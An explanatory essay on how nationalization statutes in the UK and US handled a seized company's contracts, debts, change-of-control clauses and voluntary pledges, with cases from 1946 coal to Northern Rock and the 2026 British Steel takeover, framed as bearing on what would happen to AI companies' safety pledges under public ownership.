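# What nationalization laws did with the earlier contracts, debts and promises of the companies taken over, and what this suggests for AI safety pledges

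## Kinds of takeover and kinds of obligation

Nationalization is when a state takes ownership or full control of a company or its business. Governments have nationalized mines, railways, oil fields, banks and steelworks, for reasons ranging from war to rescuing a failing employer. The company already has obligations at that point, meaning everything it must do or has promised to do, such as delivering goods, repaying loans, paying pensions, compensating injuries and keeping assurances it has given the public. Who owes each obligation afterwards, if anyone, depends mostly on what exactly the state takes, what the takeover law provides, and whether anyone could have enforced the obligation in the first place.

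People now ask this about AI companies because public ownership of them has become a political proposal. Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership in AI*, reported Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a 50% public stake in companies such as OpenAI. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, went further and called for nationalization. These companies have made AI safety pledges, which are public promises about testing, safeguards, disclosure or limits on their models. A state that took over a company would have to keep, change or drop its pledges.

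Writers on AI often use "nationalization" more loosely. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a range of controls, from measures such as licenses for computing power to formal seizure at the extreme. A licensing rule leaves the company in place with its existing obligations, so inherited obligations become a problem only when controls approach formal seizure.

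### The company and its owners

A company is a legal person, separate from its shareholders. It can own land, sign contracts, borrow money and go to court in its own name. The UK Supreme Court's *Prest v Petrodel Resources Limited and others* (2013), a divorce case about houses that belonged to a husband's companies, restates the rule that a company's rights, liabilities and property are its own, even when a single owner controls it completely. Lord Sumption conceded in his judgment that this separate personality is in a sense a fiction, but he called it the whole foundation of English company and insolvency law, because outsiders rely on it when they deal with companies. A bank that lends to a company, for example, has no claim on its shareholders unless they guaranteed the loan.

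American law has the same rule and applies it when the shareholder is a state. In the US Supreme Court's *Dole Food Co. et al. v. Patrickson et al* (2003), two companies argued that they counted as instruments of Israel, which had held its interest in them through other companies. The Court disagreed because owning a company's shares does not by itself mean owning its assets, and Israel's considerable control over the two businesses was not a substitute for ownership. Courts disregard the separation between a company and its shareholders ("piercing the corporate veil") only in exceptional circumstances.

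A state can therefore take either a company's shares or its property. In a share takeover, the company continues as the same legal person. In an asset takeover, the state or a new company it sets up acquires the property, and the old company continues separately with whatever remains.

Private buyers face the same choice when they decide whether to buy a company's shares or its assets. According to LexisNexis' *Private M&A*, a share buyer gets the company with all its obligations, including ones the buyer didn't know about, while an asset buyer selects what it wants. Burges Salmon's *Guide to private company sales and acquisitions* says that after a share sale the contracts and licenses remain with the company, so customers and suppliers see very little change. A buyer of the business alone can "cherry-pick" what it takes, but it cannot so easily exclude the workforce.

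The choice between taking over a company's shares and taking over its assets matters most for obligations that nobody thought about. A forgotten obligation stays with the original company either way. After a share takeover the state owns that company and has to act to get rid of the obligation, whereas after an asset takeover the obligation is left behind unless somebody acts to transfer it. Both rules have exceptions. Some contracts let the other party withdraw if the company changes hands, and a lender with a mortgage over a factory usually keeps the mortgage when the factory gets a new owner.

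When a state takes over a company by acquiring its shares, the company still owes its own debts. The treasury is liable for them only if a minister guarantees them or a statute makes it liable. Creditors may assume that a government will not let its own company default, but that is a guess about politics and gives them no legal claim against the state.

Legislators sometimes allow both routes. The long title of the UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026* covers the transfer of both a steel company's securities (its shares and similar instruments) and its "property, rights and liabilities." Ministers have since laid regulations under the Act for British Steel. The title of those regulations, recorded in the UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act 2026 Work packageable things* (2026), shows that they concern a property transfer.

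### Five methods of takeover

Shares and assets are the basic division. The methods that governments have actually used are more various, and five of them account for most of the record:

1. Share takeover. The state buys the shares, or a statute transfers them to it. The directors may go, but the company's contracts and debts remain the company's.

2. Statutory transfer to a public board. The legislature sets up a successor body, meaning the public board or state company that will run the business, and property and contracts pass to it by force of the statute. Lawyers call this passing "vesting," and the day on which it happens is the vesting date.

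3. Purchase from a receiver. A receiver is a person who runs or sells an insolvent company's property on behalf of its secured lenders. The state can buy the working business from the receiver, as the British government did with Rolls-Royce in 1971, without buying the company.

4. Expropriation of a foreign company. The state takes a foreign investor's property, which often includes a concession: the state's own earlier grant of the right to extract a resource, on agreed terms and for a fixed period.

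5. Temporary seizure. The state runs the company for a time, usually in an emergency, and the shareholders go on owning it.

The kinds of takeover on this list overlap somewhat. An expropriation can take either shares or assets, and it differs from the other kinds because the owner is foreign and can appeal to international law and to a home government. UNCTAD's *Expropriation* (2013), from the United Nations body for trade and development, starts from the position that states have a sovereign right to take property from foreigners as well as nationals. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, lists the conditions on that right as a public purpose, a basis in law, no discrimination, and compensation. These conditions protect the investor but do not settle what happens to the investor's unpaid suppliers or its workers' pensions.

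A statute can transfer all of a company's contracts on one day without the counterparties' agreement. This is a large advantage over an ordinary purchase of assets, where a private buyer generally needs the agreement of each counterparty, and a big industrial company may have thousands of contracts. The statute also has to name a recipient. The Institute for Government's *What are the legal aspects of nationalisation?* mentions a government department, a joint venture with a private firm, a state-owned company that a contractor operates, and a specially created statutory body.

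Temporary seizure differs from the other kinds of takeover because property need not change hands. Britain has a similar law today. According to the official notes to the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025*, a minister may direct a steelmaker to use its assets in a specified way. If that fails, the legal site LexBlog explains, the government can take control of the assets and do anything a director or manager could do. It can also recover its expenses from the business. The powers do not transfer ownership, and American Legal Blogger's *UK passes emergency legislation to authorize public interest directions on use of British Steel assets* (2025) contrasts them with the bank legislation of 2008 on this point. The company remains the party to its contracts while officials decide whether it performs them, so there is room for argument about who should pay if it does not.

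### What a company can owe, and to whom

Suppose that a firm called Northmoor Chemicals makes chlorine beside a river. Northmoor is invented, and it owes one obligation of each main kind.

Northmoor has a contract to supply the city waterworks with chlorine at a fixed price for three more years. Northmoor must still deliver the chlorine, and the waterworks must still pay for it. If Northmoor stops delivering, the waterworks can claim damages for what it loses by buying elsewhere. Such a contract is a benefit as well as a burden. A new owner will want to keep it if the market price has fallen below the fixed price, but may want to get out of it if the market price has risen above that.

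Northmoor also owes a bank £20 million. The bank has already lent the money, so Northmoor only has to repay a known sum. The bank can sue for it. Because the loan is secured on the plant, the bank can also claim against the plant, ahead of creditors who have no security.

A farmer downstream is claiming damages, alleging that a leak last winter killed his fish. No court has yet ruled on whether Northmoor was at fault or what the fish were worth. Claims like this complicate a takeover because their size is unknown, and the same leak may have harmed other people who have not yet noticed. Legislators worry about such liabilities, and an amendment to the 2026 steel legislation, set out in the UK Parliament's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*, proposed that the minister publish an estimate of environmental, pension and operational liabilities before using the main transfer powers.

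The 400 employees are due wages at the end of the month and have been earning pensions for decades. They can sue on their contracts like any other creditor, and they can also strike and vote. They usually have additional legal protection too. British regulations of 2006, known as TUPE, can move staff to the new operator of a business, and a takeover statute can make its own arrangements. *British Steel nationalisation plans legal comment*, from the law firm Browne Jacobson, lists employee transfer and pension obligations among the matters that a statute would have to address in a full nationalization of British Steel.

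Some years ago Northmoor signed a deed promising the village school £10,000 a year for ten years, with nothing in return. English law does not normally enforce a one-sided promise like this, but it does if the promise is a covenant, meaning one made in a formal deed. The school can therefore sue for its money much as the bank can.

Finally, after the leak, Northmoor announced at a press conference that it would test the river every month, publish the results, and stop production if the readings passed a certain level. This is a voluntary pledge. Nobody paid for it, there is no deed, and it is hard to say whom Northmoor owes it to. Villagers can protest if the results stop appearing, and the managers may keep the promise out of conviction or fear of bad press. But a court would ordinarily have nothing to enforce unless some other law, such as a pollution permit, required the same things.

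The villagers may care more about the river pledge than about anything else Northmoor owes, but it has the least legal backing. Northmoor's other obligations either are liabilities, meaning that a court can turn them into a payment, or become liabilities once Northmoor fails to perform them. The difference affects how a transfer statute applies, because such statutes use the word "liabilities" and seldom mention promises in general.

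### What a statute can do with an obligation

If the state takes over Northmoor, the legislature can deal with each obligation in one of four ways. The table is illustrative, and a statute could assign obligations to these options quite differently.

| Treatment | Example from Northmoor | Whom the other side can pursue afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Carry it over | The successor body supplies the waterworks at the old price | The successor body |
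| Alter it | The bank must accept later repayment at a lower rate of interest | Whoever now owes the debt, on the new terms |
| Leave it with the old company | The farmer's claim stays with Northmoor, which no longer has a plant | The old company, for whatever it has left |
| Extinguish it | The covenant to the school comes to an end | Nobody, unless the statute provides compensation |

One statute can combine several of these. *The British Steel Act 1988 (Nominated Company) Order 1988* shows how, although it comes from a privatization and so the transfer runs in the other direction. A single clause passes all the property, rights and liabilities of a public corporation to a company that the minister nominates. A short cross-reference excludes the corporation's debt to the minister for its public dividend capital, a form of government funding, which the Act extinguishes.

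Britain's Parliament can force the transfer of assets and cancel or change existing contracts, as the Institute for Government explains, though human-rights law protects property and in practice pushes governments toward compensation.

Leaving an obligation with the old company can make it nearly worthless to the creditor. If Northmoor loses its plant and receives nothing, the farmer still has a valid claim, but against a company with no assets. If the state pays a fair price for the plant, the money goes to Northmoor, and the farmer may recover in full once the bank has taken its share. The obligation stays with Northmoor in both cases, so a creditor needs to know how much the state will pay as well as what the law says about the obligation.

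The river pledge does not fit the table well. A clause transferring "liabilities" probably does not cover it, because the pledge created no liability. After a share takeover, the pledge is still the company's, but the new directors can withdraw it as freely as the old ones could. The legislature could require the successor body to run the monthly tests, and the duty would then come from the statute rather than the pledge. Otherwise, the tests continue only as long as the people running the plant choose to continue them.

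## Buying the shares, from British steel to the 2008 bank rescues

If a state buys every share in Northmoor Chemicals, the waterworks keeps its chlorine contract and the farmer keeps his claim over the fish, and the takeover law needs no clause to preserve them. The drafters of Britain's share takeover laws therefore wrote almost nothing about ordinary contracts. They concentrated on exceptions, especially contracts that outgoing directors might sign at the new owner's expense and contracts that let the other party end them when ownership changes.

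### The Bank of England in 1946

The Bank of England had private stockholders until 1 March 1946. Hewitt (2026), in *A balancing act in public ownership*, counts its takeover as the first of eight major nationalizations by the postwar Labour government, and the only one that no later government even partly reversed. The *Bank of England Act 1946* has only six sections and some schedules. On a day chosen by the Treasury, it transferred all of the Bank's capital stock to the Treasury's nominee "free of all trusts, liabilities and incumbrances."

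That phrase concerns claims on the stock, such as a charge that a stockholder had given to a lender, not what the Bank itself owed. Each stockholder received government stock in exchange, and the new stock carried the same trusts and charges as the old, so a lender with security over somebody's Bank stock now had security over the government stock instead.

The government stock paid 3% a year, and each holder received enough of it to match the Bank's average dividend over the twenty years to March 1945. A holder who had averaged £12 a year in dividends therefore got £400 of government stock. Instead of dividends, the Bank had to pay the Treasury £873,180 every half-year, or about £1.75 million a year, unless the two agreed on a different sum.

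The Governor and all the directors lost their offices on the same day. The King could also revoke the Bank's charters, except for the parts that incorporated the Bank. That exception kept the old corporate body in existence, so depositors, holders of banknotes and retired clerks had the same debtor after the takeover as before. The Act therefore did not need to deal with the Bank's own contracts, and it contains nothing about them.

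The Act did change who could decide what the Bank did, by letting the Treasury give it directions in the public interest after consulting the Governor. A direction could presumably have led the Bank to break a contract, but the Act did not protect it from the resulting claim for damages.

### Steel contracts made in anticipation

Steel company directors had much longer to prepare for a takeover. Prime Minister Clement Attlee announced on 21 October 1947 that the government would nationalize the "relevant portions" of the industry. The legislation passed on 24 November 1949, and the securities did not change hands until February 1951.

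The *Iron and Steel Act 1949* (vLex, 1949) set up a public board, the Iron and Steel Corporation of Great Britain. The board took the securities of the steel companies and could exercise the rights that came with them, as any shareholder could. The companies kept their own property and contracts. Hansard (1951), the official record of Parliament, lists the companies taken, including the United Steel Companies and the Steel Company of Wales. A second list names companies, such as the Beckermet Mining Company, whose securities did not pass to the Corporation because companies on the first list already owned them all. The Corporation controlled Beckermet through its parent company, and a firm that had sold machinery to Beckermet could still bill Beckermet for it.

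The long delay worsened one weakness of share takeovers. A board that expected to lose control could sign an extravagant contract, and the company would still be bound by it once the state owned the shares. George Strauss, the Minister of Supply, gave the example of a pension of £20,000 a year for a managing director. The government's remedy was clause 13 of the steel Bill, which the House of Commons debated at length, according to Hansard.

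Clause 13 covered agreements and leases that a company had made or varied on or after 21 October 1947. If the Corporation objected that one was "not reasonably necessary" for the company's activities, or that the company had shown an "unreasonable lack of prudence" in making it, it could require the company to send the other party a notice of disclaimer. The other party could go to arbitration, where the Corporation had to prove one of the two faults. Even if it did, the tribunal would revoke the notice if the agreement or lease was a proper transaction, made in the ordinary course of business and unconnected with the nationalization law.

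If the notice stood, the law treated the contract as frustrated. A contract is normally frustrated when an outside event makes it impossible to perform, as when a concert hall burns down before the concert. Both sides are then free of their remaining duties.

Selwyn Lloyd, an opposition lawyer, objected to this outcome. When a liquidator disclaims an insolvent company's contract, the other party can at least claim its loss as a creditor. Lloyd argued that clause 13 would leave an injured supplier with no rights against either the Corporation or the company. He was probably overstating a little, because the tribunal could still decide claims arising under the agreement, and since 1943 English law has let parties to a frustrated contract recover some of what they had already paid. But the supplier would lose its expected profit from the rest of the contract, and Lloyd was right that ordinary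 insolvency law treated suppliers better.

Lloyd also calculated that the power might cover four years of contracts, from October 1947 to November 1951. He wanted it to start only when the Act passed. Strauss replied that the laws nationalizing transport, electricity and gas had similar provisions, all dating back to 19 November 1945. He said that a worried company could ask for his opinion before signing, and that very few had. The Commons voted 322 to 155 to keep the earlier date.

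The House of Lords then tried to replace the tests of necessity and prudence with a single test: whether a deal was a proper one in the ordinary course of business. In July, the Solicitor-General for Scotland pointed out that this would widen the Corporation's power, because it could escape a contract that was both necessary and prudent merely because it was unusual (Hansard, 1949). Osbert Peake, speaking for the opposition, largely accepted this and did not force a vote, so the Commons rejected the change.

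Peake did raise an example that was awkward for the government. In May 1946 a minister had assured the steel companies that compensation would allow for money they invested after that date. If a board had placed a huge order because of that assurance, an arbitrator could now have to decide whether the board had been imprudent to rely on it.

This narrow power let the state escape some contracts made in anticipation of the takeover. A coal supply contract from 1946 fell outside it unless the company had since changed the terms. A government that also wants to escape ordinary contracts has to avoid taking the shares, as British ministers did with Rolls-Royce in 1971.

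### How the state took Northern Rock

Northern Rock, a mortgage bank with assets of more than £100 billion, depended on borrowing from other banks, which cut back their lending in August 2007. On 14 September it announced that the Bank of England would give it emergency support, and customers queued to withdraw their money. They took out about £4.6 billion in a few days, according to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009). The Treasury announced a guarantee of ordinary customers' deposits on 17 September and later extended it to other borrowing, eventually covering up to £51 billion of the bank's liabilities.

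Those guarantees were separate promises by the Treasury. Northern Rock still owed its depositors their money, and the Treasury had promised to pay them if the bank could not. The state was therefore potentially liable for the bank's debts five months before it owned any of its shares.

The Treasury considered letting the bank go into administration, an insolvency procedure. Depositors would have lost access to their savings for months, and the Treasury estimated that taxpayers could lose between £2 billion and £10 billion. It looked for a private buyer instead. By February 2008 it expected the two remaining private bids to need a subsidy of £1.9 billion to £2.2 billion, compared with £1.3 billion for three years of public ownership. All these estimates depended heavily on what the bank would later sell for.

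When the crisis began, the government had no legal power to take over Northern Rock. Parliament created one in the Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008. Section 3, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Transfer of securities* (2008), let the Treasury transfer the securities of a British deposit-taking bank by order to a public owner or another company. The version reproduced there begins on 21 February 2008, and *The Northern Rock plc Transfer Order 2008* took effect at the start of the next day.

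Article 2 of the Order transferred the shares to the Treasury Solicitor, a government legal officer, as the Treasury's nominee. It reused the 1946 wording, so the shares passed free from trusts, liabilities and incumbrances. The transfer took effect even if no one handed over a share certificate or a required consent was missing. Northern Rock plc still owed all its existing debts.

### Obligations that the Order changed

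Some of Northern Rock's obligations conflicted with full state ownership. For instance, employees had rights to receive shares, and issuing any would have ended the Treasury's sole ownership. Article 4 extinguished these rights. If a branch manager had an option to buy 1,000 shares, it ceased to exist on 22 February, but her salary and notice period continued as ordinary obligations of the bank.

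Two issues of notes posed a more complicated problem. The notes were long-term debt that regulators allowed the bank to count toward its capital. One issue was for £200 million at 7.053% interest and the other for £300 million at 8.399%, so the interest totalled about £39 million a year. In some circumstances the terms required the bank to cover the interest by issuing ordinary shares. Cancelling this obligation would have deprived investors of interest they were owed. Article 5 instead allowed the Treasury to choose a substitute.

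The Treasury could pay the interest in cash to the investors' trustee, and Northern Rock would then issue shares or more notes to the Treasury Solicitor. Or the Treasury could make Northern Rock give the trustee enough extra notes to cover the interest. Either way, the bank owed nothing further for that payment.

An investor would much prefer the cash. A year's interest on £1 million of the 8.399% notes is £83,990. If the Treasury chose cash, the government would pay that amount to the investor's trustee. If it chose notes, the investor would have a further claim on a bank already in trouble, and the Treasury could modify the new notes' terms as it thought appropriate. The Order did not commit the Treasury to either choice.

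The Treasury also gained the power to remove directors and end their service contracts by written notice. The law treated the dismissal as the bank's own act. If a director's contract entitled him to, say, £400,000 on early termination, article 9 barred him from suing the Treasury, but he kept whatever claim he had against Northern Rock. The state could therefore choose its own managers immediately, and the company it now owned would pay the cost. The same Order ended the bank's covenant with its charitable foundation.

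Other provisions reduced the chance that public ownership would create new liabilities. Directors who served under the Treasury were not liable for what they did in that role, unless the Treasury waived the protection. Company law can also impose duties on a "shadow director," somebody whose instructions the real directors usually follow, but Article 17 excluded ministers, the Treasury and the Bank of England from that category for specified purposes. The government could therefore supervise Northern Rock closely with less risk of being held liable for its decisions.

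A company wholly owned by the government would normally have to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act, but Article 18 of the Order exempted Northern Rock. The financial regulator could also waive its rules for the bank without an application from the bank, if it was satisfied that the transfer made this necessary. The takeover thus made fewer changes to Northern Rock's private contracts than to its public and regulatory duties.

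### A loan with a change-of-control clause

By default, a company remains bound by its contracts after its owner changes, but this rule has a large gap because the other party may not remain bound. Many loan agreements contain a change-of-control clause, which lets the lender demand early repayment or withdraw if someone new acquires the borrower. Lenders want these clauses because they chose the borrower partly for the people who controlled it.

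Suppose Harbour Bank, an invented lender, lent Northern Rock £100 million in 2006 at 6% interest, repayable in 2011. The contract lets Harbour demand early repayment if anyone acquires more than half of Northern Rock's shares. Harbour has also agreed to lend another £20 million in March 2008, unless control of Northern Rock changes first. Harbour owes Northern Rock £5 million, which it may deduct from what Northern Rock owes it once the loan falls due (this is called set-off).

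On 22 February 2008 the Treasury Solicitor acquired all the shares. Article 12 would have changed Harbour's position as follows:

| What Harbour might want to do | Under its contract alone | With article 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand the £100 million now | It can, because control has changed | It has to wait until 2011 |
| Refuse to lend the further £20 million | It can | It has to lend in March as agreed |
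| Keep the £5 million as a set-off | It can, once it has called in the loan | It has to pay the £5 million when due |
| Collect £6 million a year in interest | It can, until repayment | It can, until 2011 |

Article 12 does this without deleting the clause. Events that would have triggered the clause "shall not be taken to have arisen," so far as they result from the takeover. If Northern Rock failed to pay its interest in August, Harbour could still call in the loan, because a missed payment is a separate event from the takeover. Article 12 also applied to contracts of the other companies in Northern Rock's consolidated accounts.

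Harbour's £100 million alone would not have made the bank fail. But lenders often also have cross-default clauses, which let one lender demand repayment because another has done so. A bank that relied on borrowed money could have faced demands for billions on its first morning in public ownership, in which case the takeover would have caused the collapse the Treasury was trying to prevent.

Harbour loses a protection it bargained for, perhaps by accepting a lower interest rate. It is less clear that Harbour loses any money, because change-of-control clauses mainly guard against a weaker or more reckless owner. The new owner here was the British Treasury, which was already guaranteeing much of the bank's debt.

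The protection did not apply when the Treasury used its power to dismiss directors, so a lender whose contract made the chief executive's removal a default could still have relied on that term. The protection might also have failed for contracts under foreign law, since a court in New York has no obligation to apply a British order to a New York contract.

Northern Rock's contracts remained intact, but the bank could still change direction. The Treasury planned to shrink it by encouraging mortgage customers to move to other lenders, and to use their repayments to pay off the emergency loans. The National Audit Office found that by the end of 2008 the bank had repaid about £3 billion more than planned. In January 2009 the government decided that the economy needed more lending, and the bank slowed the run-down. Neither decision required breaking a contract, because no customer had a right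 to a new mortgage from Northern Rock.

The bank had treated promises to lend differently. Between September 2007 and February 2008, while it relied on public support, it made more than £1.8 billion of "Together" loans, which could reach 125% of a home's value. About £1 billion of this fulfilled commitments it had made to borrowers before the crisis. Together loans later accounted for a disproportionate share of repossessions, so honoring the commitments was probably expensive.

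### Dividing Bradford & Bingley

The Treasury used the 2008 Act again on 29 September 2008, for another mortgage bank, Bradford & Bingley. This time it split the business, transferring the branches and the savings accounts, worth about £20 billion, to Abbey National, a British bank owned by Santander of Spain. The Treasury took the shares of Bradford & Bingley, which kept the mortgage loans it had made and most of its debts other than the savings accounts.

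A savings account is a debt that the bank owes to the saver. When Bradford & Bingley's savings accounts moved to Abbey overnight, its savers had a new debtor without being asked to agree. Its bondholders were still owed money by what remained of Bradford & Bingley, which the state now owned.

Abbey would not have accepted £20 billion of debts without money to match, so Britain's deposit insurance scheme contributed about £14 billion and the Treasury about £4 billion. Both could then claim this money back from Bradford & Bingley. The old bank's debt to its savers had in effect become a debt to the scheme and the state, which it would repay as homeowners paid off their mortgages.

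Northern Rock's creditors had all stayed with one company, but at Bradford & Bingley the government chose which creditors would move to a healthy bank. This benefited savers, who were also the people most likely to start another run. The creditors left behind had more reason to worry, because the branches and savings business had gone and the value of their claims now depended on how well the remaining mortgages performed.

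### Contract repudiation at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

On 6 September 2008 the United States took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two shareholder-owned companies that bought and guaranteed a large part of the country's mortgages. Their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, placed them in conservatorship. A conservator runs a troubled company with the powers of its directors and shareholders. The Treasury promised to invest up to $100 billion in each company, and received preferred shares and the right to buy 79.9% of the ordinary shares for almost nothing. Private investors kept the rest, so the government took over control more than ownership.

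Both companies remained the same legal persons and were still bound by their contracts. In the Housing and Economic Recovery Act of 2008, however, Congress had given the conservator the power to repudiate them. The conservator can repudiate a contract if it considers performance burdensome and decides that repudiation would help the orderly administration of the company's affairs. It must do so within a reasonable period after its appointment.

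The other party can claim damages, but the statute limits them to "actual direct compensatory damages," measured at the date of the conservator's appointment, and expressly excludes lost profits. Suppose a software firm has three years left on a contract with Fannie Mae, expects to make $2 million a year from it, and has spent $500,000 on equipment that is useless to anyone else. If the conservator repudiates the contract, the firm has a reasonable argument for recovering the $500,000. It cannot recover the $6 million in expected profit, which would be the main part of its claim in an ordinary breach lawsuit.

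Clause 13 of the British steel Bill applied only to contracts made after a certain date, and an arbitrator could test the Corporation's reasons. The American power covers both old and new contracts and relies mainly on the conservator's own judgment. But the software firm keeps a claim for some of its loss, whereas Selwyn Lloyd had complained that British suppliers would have no such claim.

The American statute also has a counterpart to article 12. The conservator can generally enforce a contract even if it says it ends when a conservator takes over. Together these powers let the conservator keep the contracts it finds useful and get out of the ones it finds expensive, a choice the counterparty doesn't have.

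### The AIG bonuses

The government had no such power over AIG, an American insurance group that nearly collapsed in September 2008. The Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion, and the government received a 79.9% stake. AIG did not go into bankruptcy or conservatorship, and legally it was an ordinary company with a very large new shareholder.

In early 2008, before the rescue, AIG promised retention payments to employees of its Financial Products unit, whose trades caused much of the damage. About $165 million fell due in March 2009, and the news caused public fury. Edward Liddy, the chief executive the government had brought in after the rescue, called the payments distasteful. But AIG made them after its lawyers advised that they were legally binding, and that under Connecticut's wage law employees who went unpaid might recover double the amount and their legal fees.

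The Treasury looked for a legal way to stop the payments and did not find one in time. On 19 March the House of Representatives voted 328 to 93 for a 90% tax on bonuses at companies that had received large bailouts, but the proposal never became law. Some employees agreed to give money back under public pressure.

Critics at the time doubted that the contracts were as binding as AIG's lawyers claimed, and no court settled the point. Still, the government faced this difficulty because it had chosen to take a stake in the company. Its 79.9% interest gave it great influence over AIG's future decisions, including the terms of any new bonus plan, but no more right to ignore an employment contract than a private majority shareholder would have had. The rescue protected the bonuses as well as AIG's trading partners. If AIG had gone bankrupt, the employees would have been in line with other creditors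 and might have received much less.

### The permanent powers

The Banking (Special Provisions) Act was an emergency law, and the Treasury could use its transfer powers for only one year. Parliament replaced them with permanent powers in the Banking Act 2009, which became law on 12 February 2009. It let the authorities sell a failing bank to a private buyer, move its business to a temporary "bridge bank" owned by the Bank of England, or take it into temporary public ownership. They could transfer shares or property and, as Article 12 had done, provide that the transfer would not trigger default clauses.

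The Act also created a special insolvency procedure for banks, to get insured depositors their money quickly or move their accounts elsewhere. The lack of such a procedure in 2007 had been one of the Treasury's main reasons for keeping Northern Rock out of administration. The state now has less need to rescue a whole bank, including its other creditors, just to protect people's savings.

Parliament has since taken much the same approach to steel. The Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act received royal assent on 15 July 2026, according to the UK Parliament. A day later, Associated Press' *U.K. nationalizes Chinese-owned British Steel to protect nation’s steelmaking capacity* (2026) reported the takeover of British Steel, whose Chinese owners had moved to close its blast furnaces. The *Legislative Consent Memorandum* (2026) from Senedd Cymru, the Welsh parliament, explains each clause of the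 Bill as it stood in June.

Several of the share-transfer clauses closely resemble the Northern Rock Order. Ministers can arrange for the takeover not to count as a default under the company's contracts, and can remove directors or change their service contracts. A court can make an order about a "detrimental transaction" that the company entered into during a set period, which addresses the same worry as clause 13 in 1949.

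A takeover by transfer of securities can change the position of some creditors, because the Bill defines "securities" to include bonds and other debt instruments as well as shares. If ministers used the power to take a steelmaker's bonds, the company would owe the money to the state instead of the bondholders. The bondholders would lose their claim on the company and would have to rely on whatever the compensation scheme provided.

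The Bill also gives ministers more power than the Northern Rock Order did to rewrite contracts after a share takeover. Under clause 37, a minister can cancel or modify an arrangement between the steel company and a third party, or substitute a new party to it. The regulations must provide for reasonable consideration, and the minister can impose new duties only as far as the continued operation of the business requires. A supplier to a steelmaker therefore cannot rely on the ordinary rule that a change of owner does not affect its contract.

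The takeover of British Steel was a property transfer, so the wording of the regulations determines whether a particular supplier's contract moved with the furnaces.

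## Transferring contracts by statute to a public board, British coal and later laws

In 1946 the British Parliament had to decide which contracts would move with the coal industry's property. Roughly 800 companies mined coal, and the Labour government wanted one public body, the National Coal Board, to run their pits. The *Coal Industry Nationalisation Act 1946* transferred the mines and equipment to the Board, but not the companies' shares. Most of the property moved on 1 January 1947, the vesting date the minister set. The companies continued to exist without their pits and received compensation.

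If Parliament had transferred only the property, the companies would have had no pits from which to supply their customers from New Year's Day, and the firms that sold timber and machinery to the mines would have lost their main buyers. The Act therefore also transferred the contracts that kept the mines working, but it left the companies responsible for their own borrowing.

### How the coal contracts moved

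The Second Schedule to the *Coal Industry Nationalisation Act 1946* sets out the detailed rules. They applied to terms that a colliery company had agreed to for its coal business. From the vesting date, those terms bound the Board, and the Board could enforce them, as if it had been a party to the contract instead of the company.

The Schedule dealt with individual terms rather than whole contracts. If a company had signed one contract with a builder to repair both its pithead and a cinema it owned, only the pithead terms went to the Board. Regulations could then replace that contract with two separate ones.

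The Board had to do whatever a contract required on or after the vesting date, and the old company remained responsible for anything due earlier. The exception was payment for earlier deliveries, which was still owed to or by the old company even if it fell due after the Board took over. A customer who received coal in December and had until February to pay owed the money to the old company, and a timber merchant with an unpaid bill for pit props delivered in December had to collect from the old company.

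Terms about loans, other financing and pensions did not transfer to the Board. Patent and design licenses did not transfer either, except those an employee had granted to the company. The Act had a separate procedure for patents useful in mining. If the Board asked for such a patent and the owner objected, an arbitrator could let the owner keep it and give the Board a license to use the invention.

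The Board and the old company could agree to leave a contract with the old company. The customer could object and take the matter to arbitration, since it might reasonably not want to depend on a company with no mine. A customer normally had six years to sue for breach of contract, but only three if it was suing the Board.

### Contracts made after the 1945 election

Coal owners knew early that they would probably lose their mines, because Labour had promised to nationalize coal and its election victory was announced on 26 July 1945. The anti-abuse rule in section 7 of the Act applied retroactively from 1 August, six days after the announcement.

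The Board could reject terms that a company had agreed to or changed from that date, but only if the terms were not reasonably necessary for the coal business or the company had agreed to them with "unreasonable want of prudence." It had twelve months to act from the day it would otherwise have become liable. The other party could then go to arbitration, where the arbitrator decided whether the Board was right and how much of the contract should pass to the Board.

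Three years later, clause 13 of the steel Bill used nearly the same two grounds, but it also protected proper transactions in the ordinary course of business. The coal Act had no such protection, so a machinery firm that had made an ordinary sale to an imprudent colliery company could lose its contract.

A successful rejection released every party from the contract. The machinery firm no longer had to deliver the machines, and it could not demand performance from the old company in place of the Board. The Act therefore ended the rejected terms, although it could easily have left them binding on the company that had agreed to them. Perhaps ministers thought it unfair to hold a company to a contract for mining equipment when it no longer had a mine.

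The Act also used the date of 1 August 1945 in a section that helped the owners. A company that expects to lose its pit has little reason to invest in it, so the Act refunded, in cash, capital spending that the minister had authorized after that date. Owners therefore had a reason to keep investing, as well as a warning against signing extravagant contracts.

### Four obligations of one colliery company

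Aldwick Collieries, an invented company, shows how these rules fit together.

In June 1945 Aldwick agreed to supply a steelworks with 10,000 tons of coal a month at £2 a ton until the end of 1948. The Board must deliver that coal from January 1947, even if it costs more than £2 a ton to mine, because it cannot reject a contract made before August 1945. The steelworks pays Aldwick £20,000 for December's coal and pays the Board for January's. If Aldwick had cut the price to £1.50 in May 1946, the Board could have challenged the new price but not the quantity. Section 7 does not settle whether a successful challenge would have restored the £2 price.

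In October 1945 Aldwick hired a manager for five years at £3,000 a year. This contract also passes to the Board, but the Board has until the end of 1947 to reject it. If it does so on 1 October 1947, the manager loses three years' pay, or £9,000, and cannot claim it from the Board or Aldwick. Once rejected, the contract is legally treated as never having passed to the Board, so he and the Board also have to settle what he should receive for the nine months he has already worked there.

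The manager is also in a weaker position than a supplier would be. When the Board rejected a contract of personal service, the employee could go to arbitration only if the Minister of Fuel and Power consented. The same minister appointed the Board's members, so the manager needs permission from the Board's political superior to challenge it. Parliament may have feared that directors would reward themselves and their friends before leaving, but the rule also applied to an honest engineer on a normal salary.

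Aldwick also owes a bank £100,000, secured on its main colliery. Aldwick keeps the debt, and under section 5(6) the colliery passes to the Board free of the mortgage. The bank can no longer seize the mine, but it has a claim on the compensation for it. The debt does not reduce that compensation, because the valuers had to estimate what the property would have fetched in an open sale without the mortgage. If the colliery is valued at £80,000, the bank can take all of that and pursue Aldwick for the other £20,000 as an ordinary creditor. The bank may have to wait for the valuation, and most compensation was in government stock rather than cash.

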